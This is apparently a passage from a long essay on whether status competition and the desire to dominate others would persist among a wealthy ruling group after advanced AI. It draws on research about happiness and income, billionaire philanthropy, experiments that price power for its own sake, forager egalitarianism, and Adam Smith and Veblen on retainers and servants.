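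The Easterlin paradox would be only weak evidence about status even if everyone accepted it, because growth could fail to make people happier for other reasons. People get used to what they have, whatever their neighbours own, and O'Connor's review also mentions pollution, unemployment and declining social ties as possible reasons. He notes that most countries in the long-run data did become happier, though not in step with their growth, which would be hard to explain if happiness depended only on rank.

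### Entering a different contest

Competition for status might ease because people don't all have to enter the same contest. The writer Will Wilkinson argues that the number of rankings can grow, even though each ranking has a fixed number of places. Every new sport, musical genre or hobby creates another first place. Ten villagers could each come first in something, and abundance would give them time to practise.

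Farrell (2006), in *Class, Flatus, Parties*, replies that people rank the contests too. A world-class Scrabble player knows that a world-class footballer gets invited to better parties, and an office worker whom everyone looks down on doesn't forget it when he wins an online game at home. In the discussion below his post, Farrell concedes that people disagree about which contests matter most, but maintains that infinitely many contests would make everyone happy only if the contests were unrelated.

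This objection seems right against the strong claim that the problem disappears, but it is less persuasive against the weaker claim that more contests help. A mathematician who answered Farrell said that people in the profession know outsiders think them half crazy and still regard themselves as the cream of the cream. If groups disagree about whose contest is best, more people can believe they are near the top of one that matters. A contest still needs enough rivals or spectators to make winning worthwhile, which limits the number of useful contests. None of them will satisfy someone who wants to be ahead of the whole society.

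People can also change whom they compare themselves with. Suppose that in the first society of the table, everyone with less than $50,000 moves to a separate town and stops comparing themselves with the rest. Each of them now outranks twice the share of people she did before, still spends half her income on display, and is twice as satisfied. But the people who stay no longer have anyone with less than $50,000 to outrank. The richest of them now has to spend $75,000 on display instead of $50,000, and all of them are worse off. People near the top may therefore want those below them to keep competing.

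Abundance could also lower the stakes of competition. In *Which Inequality?*, Hopkins and Kornienko (2010) consider contests for things like jobs, university places and spouses, where the best prizes go to the people who rank highest. When the prizes are more equal, people in the low and middle ranks put in less effort and are better off. If losers live almost as well as winners, this sort of competition should ease considerably, though people would still want to win for its own sake.

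### Taxing display

The economist Robert Frank has long described the pursuit of relative position as a social dilemma, in which choices that make sense for each person leave everyone worse off. CUSP's *Why do we still worship at the altar of economic growth?* mentions two of his phrases for it, a consumers' "arms race" and "luxury fever". He proposes taxing the spending that people use to compete.

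In the display game, a 100% tax on display would work very well. The woman with $60,000 would still spend $30,000, but $15,000 of it would go to the government. Everyone's display would fall by half, so she would outrank as many people as before, and the government could spend the revenue on clinics or parks. Unlike an agreement to stop competing, the tax would let the same yacht owner win, but with a smaller yacht.

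Whether everyone gains depends on why people compete. Hopkins finds that if people dislike being behind but take no pleasure in being ahead, the best policy for society can make the rich worse off, because they pay for harm that falls only on those below them. He compares them to a factory that pollutes a river but doesn't suffer from the pollution. If people also enjoy being ahead, everyone can be better off with less display, so the tax might be easier to agree on.

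However, a tax on yachts could push people to compete over things that are harder to tax, such as how many followers or servants they have. The tax also has to come from an authority that the people competing cannot overrule. The richest people in a democracy can sometimes block a tax, and a ruling group would have nobody above it to impose one.

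## Do the very rich stay driven by status?

A billionaire can buy any food, house or medical treatment on sale, so another billion adds little to her comfort. If people lost interest in status once they had met their material wants, the very rich should care about it less than anyone. But few of them answer surveys, and the researchers who have reached them have mostly asked how satisfied they are, which gives only indirect evidence of what they want.

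### Does satisfaction stop rising?

Someone who wanted only comfort and security should gain nothing from more money once she had enough of both. In a 2010 paper, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that happiness levelled off above an income of about $60,000 to $90,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, found no such levelling off in 1.7 million reports he collected from 33,391 working Americans. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), both day-to-day feelings and satisfaction with life rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, as steeply for high earners as for low ones.

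Killingsworth and Kahneman later studied the question together. Killingsworth told Nautilus in *Does More Money Make Us Happier?* (2023) that they had good data for incomes up to about $500,000 a year. They found that happiness stopped rising with income only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, at around $100,000. For everyone else, he said, a 10% rise in income went with the same gain in happiness at any income level.

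Killingsworth compared his respondents with two groups of wealthy people surveyed by other researchers. According to Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), life satisfaction on a 7-point scale averaged just above 4 for people earning $15,000 to $30,000, about 4.6 for those earning around $100,000, and between 5.5 and 6 for the wealthy. The study doesn't prove that money causes happiness, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where he is a senior fellow.

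Within each of the two surveys of the wealthy, satisfaction seems to rise less with wealth than it does in these averages, which imply that it keeps rising well after material needs are met.

In the older study, *Happiness of the Very Wealthy*, Diener, Horwitz and Emmons (1985) wrote to 100 people on the 1983 Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, all worth at least $125 million, and to 100 people picked from telephone directories in the same places. Forty-nine of the rich and 62 of the others replied. The rich said they were happy 77% of the time, against 62% for the others. On a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 6, they scored 4.77 against 3.70, a difference of about one standard deviation. Still, on another measure of happiness, 37% of the rich scored below the average for the others, and one man with an enormous self-made fortune could not remember ever having been happy.

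Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, used two much larger surveys, which a market research firm ran in 17 countries for a bank. The first covered 2,129 people worth at least $1.5 million. People with $3 million to $8 million were no more satisfied than those with less than $3 million. People with $8 million to $15 million were more satisfied than that lowest group by 0.15 standard deviations. The difference for people with over $15 million was 0.10, too small to be sure of. In the second survey, of 2,026 people worth at least $1 million, only those with more than $10 million were happier than the least wealthy, by 0.16 standard deviations. In both surveys, people who had earned their money were slightly happier than people who had inherited or married into it, by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

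Diener's scale starts at 0 and Donnelly's at 1, so comparing them means adding a point to the Forbes group's average, which makes it 5.77. The average in Donnelly's first survey, where the typical respondent had between $3 million and $8 million, was 5.82. The two surveys used different wording in different decades, and the Forbes group had only 49 people, but this comparison shows no sign that people with over $100 million are more satisfied than people with several million. Most of the apparent rise at the top of Killingsworth's curve comes from the difference between his own respondents, who were all American, and the millionaires, three-quarters of whom lived outside the United States.

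Even if happiness kept rising with income, that would not show why the rich gain from having more. Diener and colleagues suggested that exciting work might make rich people happy, or that happy people might be better at getting rich. They also suggested that money stops mattering once a person can afford whatever her subculture considers important. If so, no fixed sum would always be enough, because the standard would depend on her social circle.

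### Ten times more

Donnelly and colleagues asked people in their second survey how much more wealth would raise their happiness by one point out of ten. The most common answer, from 37%, was that no increase would. Another 22% said they would need to double their wealth, and 18% said they would need 50% more. The researchers then asked how much wealth would make them extremely happy, leaving out those who were already close to that or had just said that more money wouldn't help. Of the rest, 27% chose ten times their present wealth, 25% chose five times and 23% chose double.

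The answers did not depend on how much people already had. Someone with $10 million was about as likely as someone with $1 million to say that she needed ten times as much as she had. This fits the idea that the rich compare themselves with whoever is just above them, but it also fits the idea that people get used to their own standard of living and judge any improvement in proportion to it, without considering rank.

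*The more you have, the more you want?* (Wang, Jetten and Steffens, 2020) measured the desire for wealth and status directly. In a survey of over 1,000 Americans, people of higher income and social class agreed more strongly with statements such as "I want to have lots of money". Data on more than 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions showed the same pattern, although a sample that large would reveal even a trivial difference.

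The researchers then ran experiments to test whether having more makes people want more. Participants imagined starting a new life in a fictitious society called Bimboola. Some chose among mansions, sports cars and luxury skiing holidays, and others among shabby houses, old cars and an afternoon of window-shopping. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Zhechen Wang writes that those given the luxury options afterwards said they wanted wealth more than the others did. They were also more likely to agree that their wealth defined who they were, which the researchers think explains the difference.

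Few of these participants are likely to have been rich outside Bimboola, and choosing mansions for ten minutes is very different from owning one. A wealthy person who agrees that she would "like to be wealthy" may only mean that she wants to stay wealthy. Still, the studies count against the view that desire for wealth and status fades as people get more of them. *Restless in an Unequal World* (Wang, Jetten and Steffens, 2023) later found that economic inequality also strengthens both desires. A society whose ruling group owned almost everything would be more unequal than any in that paper.

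In *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires*, Smeets, Whillans and colleagues compared wealthy Dutch people with the general population in two studies, the larger with 863 wealthy respondents and 1,232 others. The wealthy worked just as many hours as everyone else. Presumably many of them could have stopped, so they were getting something from work besides a living, but that could as easily be interest or company as status.

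### Respect from peers

Wealth may be a poor measure of rank. *The Local Ladder Effect* (Anderson, Kraus and colleagues, 2011) compared income with sociometric status, the respect and admiration a person has in face-to-face groups. In the first study, 80 members of 12 American student groups, such as sororities, rated one another. Students one standard deviation higher in sociometric status were, on average, 0.35 standard deviations higher in wellbeing, while the figure for family income relative to the rest of the group was 0.02.

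Anderson and colleagues found the same contrast in their other samples. Among 315 Americans surveyed online, respect predicted wellbeing far better than income and education did. Business graduates' wellbeing rose and fell with their status as they moved into their first jobs, but household income did not predict it. In another study, imagining a highly respected person made participants feel worse, but they felt no worse after imagining very rich people than after imagining very poor ones.

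Anderson and colleagues quote Bertrand Russell's observation that beggars envy more successful beggars, not millionaires. If billionaires are like beggars in this respect, getting richer won't give them the highest status among the people they compare themselves with, because the people they meet will be richer too. A more hopeful reading of the finding is that a tycoon whose old friends think well of him may have all the standing he needs, without taking any from others. When Anderson and colleagues controlled for how accepted the online respondents felt, the link between respect and wellbeing became too weak to distinguish from zero. They see acceptance as one of the ways respect makes people happy, but people may have mostly wanted acceptance itself.

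None of these samples was wealthy, so applying the result to billionaires is guesswork. Diener and colleagues' survey, which asked what makes people happy, provides a little direct evidence. Independent raters scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it reflected various needs. The rich scored higher than the others for esteem (0.66 against 0.46) and lower for bodily needs such as health (0.44 against 0.76). But esteem included self-respect, the raters agreed only moderately about what counted as esteem, and the overall pattern narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups scored highest for love (1.33 for the rich and 1.25 for the others).

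### What billionaires do with their money

Yachts, football clubs and famous paintings are the purchases people most readily attribute to status, but a painting's price can't show why someone bought it. A useful test would be whether the owner would be as happy with a perfect copy, or with the original if nobody else could ever know he owned it. Such purchases can also use up only part of a large fortune. The world's 3,428 billionaires own $20.1 trillion, or nearly $6 billion each on average, according to City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World's Billionaires List* (2026). At a return of 5% a year, the average billionaire could spend over $290 million annually without getting any poorer.

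*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, presents and then questions an argument that people this rich would give most of their money away. On this argument, spending on oneself has steep diminishing returns, whereas the desire to do good may be close to linear, so that the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. Even a weak desire to help others should then account for most of a person's spending once they are rich enough.

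Suppose a woman's satisfaction in a given year is

ln(c) + g/10

where c is what she spends on herself and g is what she gives away, both in millions of dollars. A further million spent on herself adds about 1/c, and a further million given away adds 1/10. She keeps everything until she is spending $10 million a year on herself, and gives away every dollar after that. With $20 million a year she gives half. With $290 million she gives 97%.

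Billionaires give away a small share of what their wealth could earn. Forethought put their wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at 5%, and their giving at about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that yield. Their wealth has since grown by a quarter, so if they still give $50 billion, the share has fallen to 5%. They would have to give about $63 billion to keep the share unchanged.

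The 400 richest Americans had given away $319 billion over their lifetimes, $32 billion more than a year earlier, according to Graphic Online's *Here is why America's Richest Billionnaires are getting richer, according to Forbes*, a reprint of a 2025 Forbes article. That increase is about 10% of a 5% return on their combined $6.6 trillion fortune. But their fortunes actually grew by $1.2 trillion that year, which makes the increase in giving less than 3% of the growth. By September 2026 they had gained a further $1.4 trillion, according to CultureMap Houston's *Houston oil tycoon is city's richest billionaire for 2026, Forbes finds* (2026).

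Giving varies widely around the average. Forbes found that 40% of the 400 had given away less than 1% of their wealth, while eleven had given at least 20%. Warren Buffett had given $64.8 billion and has promised to give away more than 99% of his fortune.

Promises like his make the annual figures hard to interpret, because someone who means to leave everything to charity can look miserly until she dies. Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates founded the Giving Pledge in 2010 for billionaires willing to give away at least half their wealth. Fortune (2025) reports that only nine of the pledge's 256 signatories have done so, and that the original 57 American signatories have grown 166% richer after inflation. But the pledge allows people to give through their wills, so most signatories haven't broken it, though they have kept control of the money in the meantime.

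Forethought tentatively concludes that even vastly greater wealth might not raise the share that people spend on helping others, because other desires can be linear too. The essay's examples are people who want ever more shrines to themselves, or bigger galactic art installations than a rival has. In the example above, suppose that outdoing a rival adds 1/9 for every million dollars, slightly more than giving does. The woman would then spend $9 million a year on herself, everything else on the rivalry, and nothing on charity. A person with several desires that have no diminishing returns would spend the whole surplus on the strongest, even if it is only slightly stronger than the others. A contest between equally rich rivals, like Bostrom's two yacht owners, could absorb any amount of money in this way.

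### Giving as a contest

Generosity brings prestige, so a person who gives away a fortune may still be competing for status. The Chronicle of Philanthropy ranks the 50 biggest American donors each year. Those on the 2025 list gave $22.4 billion that year, according to the newsletter Wyde. Forbes scores each of the 400 richest Americans from 1 to 5 for generosity.

In April 2026 the editor of Forbes, Randall Lane, announced a ranking meant to use billionaires' rivalry to encourage giving. Good Good Good's *Forbes announces 'True Net Worth' to track how much billionaires give away* (2026) explains that the ranking adds past gifts back to a person's fortune, along with the growth that money would have earned if kept. Gates moves from 19th richest in the world to 2nd. The novelist MacKenzie Scott, who has given away more than $26 billion since her divorce from Jeff Bezos, moves from 84th to 26th.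 On the ordinary list, giving money away lowers a donor's position. If billionaires care about their place, the new ranking should lead some of them to give more. Whether it does would be a better test of their motives than asking them.

Lane also complained that the five richest people had given away 0.9% of their net worth, while the average American gives 2% of their income. The comparison is unfair because the first figure is a share of wealth and the second is a share of income. By Forethought's figures, billionaires give a larger share of their notional income than most people give of their wages.

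Some evidence suggests that donors respond to what their peers expect. A wealthy Canadian donor told the Financial Post that rich Americans give money away as a matter of course, but that he could name 100 very rich Canadians who give nothing. Fortune (2026), which repeats his remark, reports that Americans as a whole gave 1.22% of their income to charity in 2021 and Canadians 0.55%. Habits, religion or tax rules could explain much of that gap, but a custom of giving among the rich would naturally contribute to it.

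MacKenzie Scott is a counterexample to the idea that the very rich give to compete for status. She gave $7.17 billion to about 225 organisations in 2025 without conditions, and she rarely speaks in public. Fortune (2026) quotes her view that generosity engages the same pleasure centres in the brain as food and sex. She appears to give because she likes giving, although someone could also win prestige by appearing not to want it. Competitive philanthropy also doesn't easily explain the much larger number of billionaires who give almost nothing, though they may compete in other ways. Elon Musk, whom Forbes ranks near the bottom for generosity, replies that his companies are themselves philanthropy, according to IBTimes UK's *World's Richest Man, Least Generous?* (2026).

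When a rich man pays for a hospital to get his name over the door, his motive matters less to the patients than the hospital does. Competition for admiration through giving could do a lot of good in a world with a ruling group, if its members wanted admiration and others were free to withhold it. But it works only while donors have something that other people lack. If everybody already had a good hospital, a rich man would have to find another way to be generous or to win admiration.

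### From billionaires to rulers

People who care intensely about winning may be more likely to build fortunes, in which case the behaviour of billionaires is weak evidence of what wealth does to anyone else. Heirs make a better comparison because they did not have to compete for their money. Cecilia Conrad, who runs the philanthropic organisation Lever for Change, has said that women and people who did not create their own fortunes often seem less attached to their money, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*. The eleven most generous members of the Forbes 400 include three widows of wealthy businessmen and Scott, whose Amazon shares came from her divorce. This evidence is only an impression and a handful of cases, but both suggest a selection effect.

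Founders got rich by competing, so they are a selected group and may not be typical of people in general. This matters less for conclusions about rulers, who would probably also have competed for their position. If the race to control powerful AI rewards the same ambition as building a company, today's founders may be a fairly good guide to who would win it. A ruler who inherited power or gained it by chance might be more like an heir to a fortune.

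Another difficulty is that billionaires still have practical reasons to want more. A second billion is insurance against losing the first, and it can buy a newspaper or a politician's attention. For a founder whose fortune is in company shares, giving them away can mean giving up control of the company. So a billionaire who keeps accumulating wealth may want safety or influence and not care about rank. A ruler with obedient AI and no rivals would have much less need of either, and we can't tell from billionaires how much of that ruler's ambition would remain.

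The predicted wealth is also far outside anyone's experience. Forethought expects the people who make society's decisions after advanced AI to be millions or even billions of times richer than today's decision-makers. On Killingsworth's averages for low and middle earners, each doubling of income goes with about 0.2 of a point of satisfaction. Becoming a million times richer takes about 20 doublings, which would add about four points and lift a millionaire from 5.8 to nearly 10 on a scale that stops at 7. The relationship must stop holding at some point, but the data don't show where.

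The largest wealth gap that anyone has studied directly is in Diener and colleagues' survey, where the richer group had at least a thousand times the wealth of the average person in the other. The two groups had nearly the same ideas about what makes people happy. Both put family and friends first, and esteem perhaps mattered slightly more to the richer group. It would be surprising if another thousandfold increase ended the concern for esteem. But people can have esteem without depriving anyone else of it, and none of these surveys included questions about whether the rich would mind if everyone else became rich too, or whether they liked telling other people what to do.

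## Is the wish for power over others a desire of its own?

A woman who wants to run the company she works for may want a higher salary, job security, or an end to taking orders from an incompetent boss. She may also enjoy giving orders. Any of these motives would lead her to apply, so we can't tell from her application which one she has. Economists have tried to find out by designing games in which power brings no money, safety or extra freedom, and seeing whether anyone still pays for it.

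### What is a decision worth?

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) paired a principal (the boss) with an agent (the subordinate). Whoever held the right to decide picked one of two projects, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent, and chose how much effort to put into it. Effort cost money but made success more likely. The principal started with the right to decide and set the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand it over.

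At exactly that level, she should find keeping control and giving it up equally attractive. Each option is a lottery with some chance of success and some payment to both people. Later, the principals put a value on the two lotteries with no decision attached to either. Suppose one of them valued the lottery from delegating at $12 and the lottery from keeping control at $10. She had earlier treated the two options as equal, so being in charge must have been worth $2 to her. Neither her attitude to risk nor concern for the agent's earnings can explain the gap, because both would also affect how she valued the lotteries on their own.

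Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of people valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them. They valued it more when the stakes were higher and when the principal's and agent's interests were more closely aligned. The second result would be odd if people valued the right because it let them override somebody. But a principal who keeps control both decides what happens to the agent and stops the agent from deciding what happens to her. Bartling and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two.

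### Paying to choose someone else's pay

*Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2020) describes an experiment in which the other person posed no threat. Each of 288 students at Pennsylvania State University started a round with $12.30, as did an anonymous partner. For a price of up to $2, the student could set the partner's pay anywhere from $0 to $16.30. The partner made no decisions, so the student did not need this power for protection.

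Some students might have paid because they wanted their partner to receive a particular sum. To identify them, Pikulina and Tergiman later offered each student the result she had bought as a fixed package. For example, a student who had paid $1 and given her partner $5 could choose either that result again, with $11.30 for herself and $5 for her partner, or $12.30 each. If she had wanted her partner to get $5, she should have chosen the same result, so a student who took $12.30 each had apparently paid the dollar for the act of choosing.

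Of the 178 students whose choices were consistent, 27.5% paid for power alone and another 4.5% paid partly for power and partly for the result. (The paper's figure of 36% for people with preferences about power includes about 4% who disliked having it.) Those who wanted power alone would pay $1.08 on average, nearly 9% of their earnings. Nearly half of the 178 would not pay for either. When Pikulina and Tergiman included the students whose choices were erratic, 25.3% paid for power alone.

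Some students might have bought power out of boredom, so the researchers made everyone type something after each decision, whether or not they had paid. Two variations of the game are better evidence against boredom. Almost nobody paid for power when the partner was a charity, or when paying only made a computer set the partner's pay at random. The buyers seem to have wanted to set another person's pay themselves.

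They cared much less about which amount they chose. Students who paid for the result nearly always gave their partner the maximum. Those who paid for power alone gave $9.91 on average, with amounts ranging from almost nothing to the maximum. Their partners would typically have done better if left alone. This looks more like indifference than malice. When Pikulina and Tergiman capped the partner's pay at $12.30 so that students could not be generous, about as many bought power, but they were willing to pay less for it.

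### Power that nobody uses

In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let people choose how much power to buy. In one round, each dollar spent let the buyer raise or lower her partner's pay by up to $2. A buyer who spent $1 and then raised her partner's pay by $1 had wasted 50 cents, unless she valued the options she didn't use. According to the summary in *Allures of Power Data* (Gidseg, 2026), 49% of people bought more power than their decisions required.

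People also played a version in which they spent real money to change a partner's points, which were worth nothing. Many spent as much on this as they had on changing the partner's pay. In all, 86% of people met at least one of Gidseg's criteria for valuing power in itself, which is a lenient standard.

In the version with real money, 28% of people only raised their partner's pay, 10% only lowered it, and 37% did both. The remaining 24% bought power at most once. The 10% who only lowered their partner's pay are the most worrying group, but power may not be all they wanted. Those of them who played for money first spent much less on power when only points were at stake, so they seem to have cared about doing actual damage.

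Buyers paid no more for power when their partner would later see what they had decided. If that is right, some people enjoy power even when nobody sees them use it, and their desire for it is distinct from the desire for recognition. Gidseg cautions that the experiment may not have made being seen vivid enough to affect what buyers paid.

The largest study, *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025), recruited 1,800 people in six countries. The researchers first found two ways of dividing money between two strangers that a participant liked equally. One participant might be indifferent between giving each stranger 2,000 points and giving one 3,000 and the other 1,500. The researchers then asked how much she would pay to choose between those divisions herself, for two new strangers, instead of leaving the choice to someone else. She had no material reason to pay, because her own earnings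 didn't depend on the choice and she didn't mind which division the strangers got.

Of the 1,514 people for whom this worked, 41.4% would pay to choose, 39.8% would pay nothing either way, and 18.8% would pay to avoid choosing. On average, people who wanted to choose would give up 8.2% of their money to do so, and people who wanted to avoid choosing would give up 4.7%. At the study's exchange rate, 8.2% came to only about 14 pence.

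These experiments make it hard to maintain that people want power only for what it brings. But they measure a very mild sort of power, since nobody in these games gave an order or overruled a refusal. Gomez-Martinez and Herz think their figures are a lower limit, because power in ordinary life involves much more than dividing small sums. However, people who like making choices for strangers may have no wish to command or humiliate them.

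### Power or independence?

In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018) distinguish three things a person might like or dislike about who decides. Freedom means her own preferences determine what happens to her. Power means her preferences determine what happens to someone else. Interference means someone else's preferences determine what happens to her.

In Neri and Rommeswinkel's experiment, one player bid in an auction for the right to make a choice that affected two people. If she lost, the other player made the choice. The researchers varied how much freedom, power and protection from interference the right gave her, to see which of these affected her bids. They also measured her attitude to risk, because a cautious person might bid high just to avoid uncertainty.

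On average, people valued the right itself at about 20% of the difference between the best and worst outcomes. Dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of them, depending on the treatment and the method of analysis. The evidence that people wanted freedom or power was weak. Neri and Rommeswinkel suggest that the apparent hunger for power in politics may be a desire for something else, such as status.

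Lammers and colleagues (2016) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In nine studies in Europe, the United States and India, they compared power as influence over other people with power as independence from them. People wanted power more when they saw a powerful position as a source of independence, but seeing it as a source of influence made no difference. Their desire for power also fell when they gained independence, but not when they gained influence.

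Earlier work by M. Ena Inesi and others, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*, supports the same conclusion. People without power wanted more choice in their own lives, and people with plenty of choice sought power less. Adam Galinsky took part in both projects, so they are not fully independent.

The results of Pikulina and Tergiman are compatible with those of Lammers and colleagues. In the auction, the loser had to accept whatever the other player chose for her, and a real employee without power has to put up with a boss. When people risk being under someone else's control, avoiding it seems to matter most to them. The students in Pennsylvania faced no such risk, and about a third of them still paid something for power over their partner.

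Averages can also hide differences between people. If some people enjoy influence and others find it a burden, influence could have no effect on the desire for power on average. Gomez-Martinez and Herz found large numbers of both kinds of people. So Lammers and colleagues may well be right about what most people want from power, but a minority could still want it after they had all the independence they could use.

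### Ten free people, or one master

All ten people in a village can run their own lives, as long as none of them decides for the others what to eat, whom to marry or when to get up. They can't all have control over other people in the same way, because one villager gains it only by reducing another's independence. If two villagers each decided what the other ate, both would be less independent and neither would be in command.

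Why people seek power matters a great deal in a world of material abundance, where machines could free everyone from having to obey an employer or a landlord. A ruler who had wanted only independence would have it too, and could leave his subjects to live as they liked. But if he wanted to decide how they lived, no amount of wealth would let him do so without taking that choice from them.

A man who only wants to be left alone may still seek power over others, because he may conclude that he is safe only when nobody is able to interfere with him. His subjects could then be just as unfree as under a ruler who enjoyed commanding them. But he should lose interest in controlling people once obedient AI had made him safe.

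### What foragers do to bullies

The wish to dominate people matters more because dominating them can work. In *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng et al., 2013), small groups of strangers had to agree on which equipment would be most useful to a crew stranded on the moon. Members whom the others found forceful and intimidating influenced the group's decision, and so did members whom the others respected for their ability. The groups gave way to the intimidating members even though they did not much like them. In a second study, people who watched recordings of the groups paid more attention to both kinds of member.

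Both of the routes to status that Henrich and Gil-White described lead to influence, and dominance works even among people who could safely ignore it. But participants could intimidate each other only through their manner, since nobody could hurt or sack anyone. The experiment also shows which behaviour gains influence, not what people want. Someone who talks over the others may care only about choosing the right equipment for the moon.

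In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that many foraging bands have no one in charge because their members, who still desire to dominate, join forces against anyone who acts on that desire. They start with gossip and ridicule. If a man goes on boasting or giving orders, they ignore him, shun him or move away, and in extreme cases they kill him. The !Kung of southern Africa insult the meat that a successful hunter brings home so that he doesn't begin to think of himself as a chief. Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the group holds down the few who would otherwise rule it.

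If he is right, customs can greatly change how people behave while leaving much of the desire in place. A band whose members had lost the wish to dominate, through breeding or education, would not need to keep watch for it. But such a custom doesn't show that everyone has the desire. People lock their doors because of a few burglars, and a band might need its rules because of one or two men in each generation. Growing up among people who mock boasters may also weaken the desire itself, and it is hard to tell from adults' behaviour whether they have lost an ambition or learned to hide it.

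Not all foragers live as equals. The Kwakiutl, whose chiefs burned blankets to shame their rivals, lived largely by fishing and gathering, and they kept slaves. Their rich salmon runs gave them stores of food that a chief could control. Evidently, whether people act on a desire to dominate can depend on what they are able to get away with. In the bands Boehm describes, they could get away with little, because anyone could leave and any man with a spear could kill the strongest hunter in his sleep. A ruler guarded by machines would have no such worry, so anyone able to restrain him would have to do so before he got the machines.

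### Who ends up in charge?

The experiments give a rough idea of how common a taste for power is, but not of how common a strong taste for dominance is. In the studies by Pikulina and Tergiman and by Gomez-Martinez and Herz, between about a quarter and two-fifths of people would pay something for power itself. Fewer would pay much for it. About 14% of Pikulina and Tergiman's students with consistent choices wanted power alone and would give up a tenth or more of their earnings for it. The 10% in Gidseg's study who only ever lowered their partner's pay are perhaps closer to what people fear in a ruler, though some of them may just have disliked having less than their partner. None of these figures measures how many people would want to command others every day for life.

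Even a rare desire could be common among rulers if it makes people compete harder for power. Suppose 10% of people have a strong taste for dominance, and they are five times as likely as others to enter politics. They would then make up about 36% of politicians. If they were also five times as likely as other politicians to reach the top, they would make up about 74% of leaders. The fivefold figure is invented, and the real advantage might be much smaller, since voters and colleagues may turn against a candidate who seems to enjoy power too much, as Boehm's foragers do.

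Gomez-Martinez and Herz found that people who would pay more to have power for its own sake put less weight on equality when they divided money between strangers. They also thought better of army rule and of strong leaders who ignore parliaments, thought worse of democracy, and more often approved of some groups ranking above others. These tendencies were modest, and they held after the researchers controlled for age, income, education and personality. Men and women did not differ in how much they would pay.

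These attitudes don't show that people like this are more likely to win power, though it would be alarming if they were. The participants were members of an online panel, and the researchers did not ask whether any of them managed other people or had run for office. Testing leaders would help, although they may have developed a taste for power by holding it. A better test would measure that taste in young people and follow them for thirty years to see who gains power.

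## Would human service become the chief status good?

A designer handbag signals status only while most people can't afford one. If machines made handbags, cars and diamonds for almost nothing, anyone could have them, and owning them would no longer signal status. Human time would still be scarce, because nobody has more than 24 hours a day. People who wanted to display their rank might therefore turn to the attention, service and obedience of others, for example by employing many servants.

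### Retainers and diamond buckles

In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith describes medieval landowners whose estates produced much more food than the people farming them needed. Without foreign trade or fine manufactures, a lord had nothing to exchange the surplus for, so he could use it only to feed retainers, even a thousand of them if there was enough food. They had nothing to give him in return, so they obeyed him. Tenants who paid a token rent, and whom he could evict at will, depended on him just as much. As late as 1745 a Highland gentleman named Cameron of Lochiel, whose rents never exceeded £500 a year, took 800 of his people with him into the Jacobite rebellion.

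Then merchants brought luxuries that a lord could enjoy by himself. In Smith's account, lords spent what would have kept a thousand men for a year on something like a pair of diamond buckles, and lost their authority over the men. They dismissed their retainers and granted tenants long leases in return for higher rents. By Smith's day a man with £10,000 a year could spend it all and command no more than ten footmen. His spending might support as many workers as before, but each of them had hundreds of other customers and could manage without him.

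Abundance might undo part of this change. If everybody had diamond buckles, a lord who wanted to impress people might return to keeping retainers. But Smith's lords kept retainers because they had nothing else to buy, whereas a ruler in a post-scarcity world could spend his fortune on palaces, spacecraft or new inventions. His subjects, if their incomes were secure, would also be even more independent than Smith's tradesmen, who still needed customers.

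Retainers also had a practical use. Smith mentions in his lectures (AdamSmithWorks, *Part II: Of Police*) that noblemen in Elizabeth I's reign still kept idle retainers "to keep the tenants in awe". A ruling group whose machines did the policing would not need retainers for that.

### The pleasure of not having to persuade

Smith writes that man's pride "makes him love to domineer", and that nothing mortifies him so much as having to persuade his inferiors, although the lords he describes later in the same book seem to have cared little for authority, since they sold it for trinkets. He uses this love of command to explain slavery. He thought slaves' work was the most expensive of all, because people who can own nothing have no reason to do more than they must. Masters still preferred slaves wherever the law allowed it and the crop was profitable enough to cover the cost, as sugar and tobacco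 were but corn was not. If he was right, planters paid for the pleasure of command, as some of Pikulina and Tergiman's students did on a much smaller scale.

The two accounts are compatible if the lords didn't notice what they were giving up. Smith stresses that the change was gradual. Each purchase was small, and no lord had to decide to give up all his power at once. A ruler who understood that he was trading away his power might refuse to do so.

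Scholars disagree about what Smith thought masters enjoyed. Daniel Luban treats the love of domination as a form of vanity, in which people dominate others to be seen as superior. Paolo Santori, in *Domination vs. Persuasion* (2025), argues that for Smith the pleasure of dominating had little or nothing to do with admiration, and came from getting others to do what one wants without having to convince them.

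A ruler of Luban's type might accept any other proof of superiority in place of servants, as the lords accepted buckles. A ruler of Santori's type would get little from hiring people, because hiring is a kind of persuasion. Smith described offering someone a shilling as an argument that doing something is in that person's interest. Obedient AI needs no persuading, so this ruler might be content with machines. But in one of the lectures that Santori quotes, Smith also mentions "a certain desire of having others below one", and owning a machine probably would not satisfy that.

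### Servants with nothing to do

The economist Thorstein Veblen, in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), explained servants as a form of display. A gentleman showed his standing by not working, and his servants added to this by being idle on his behalf, which Veblen called vicarious leisure. They also consumed on his behalf, and Veblen gives their liveries and spacious quarters as the most obvious examples. A footman who stood by a door all afternoon was good evidence of wealth because his employer was plainly wasting the footman's time. A machine that opened the door would have been much less impressive, even though it would have been more useful.

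Veblen thought personal service mattered most in societies that are formally at peace but have too much coercion and class antagonism to be truly peaceful. The chapter *Conspicuous Leisure* calls this the "quasi-peaceable" stage. A world under a ruling group might fit the description, although Veblen admitted that his outline was idealised.

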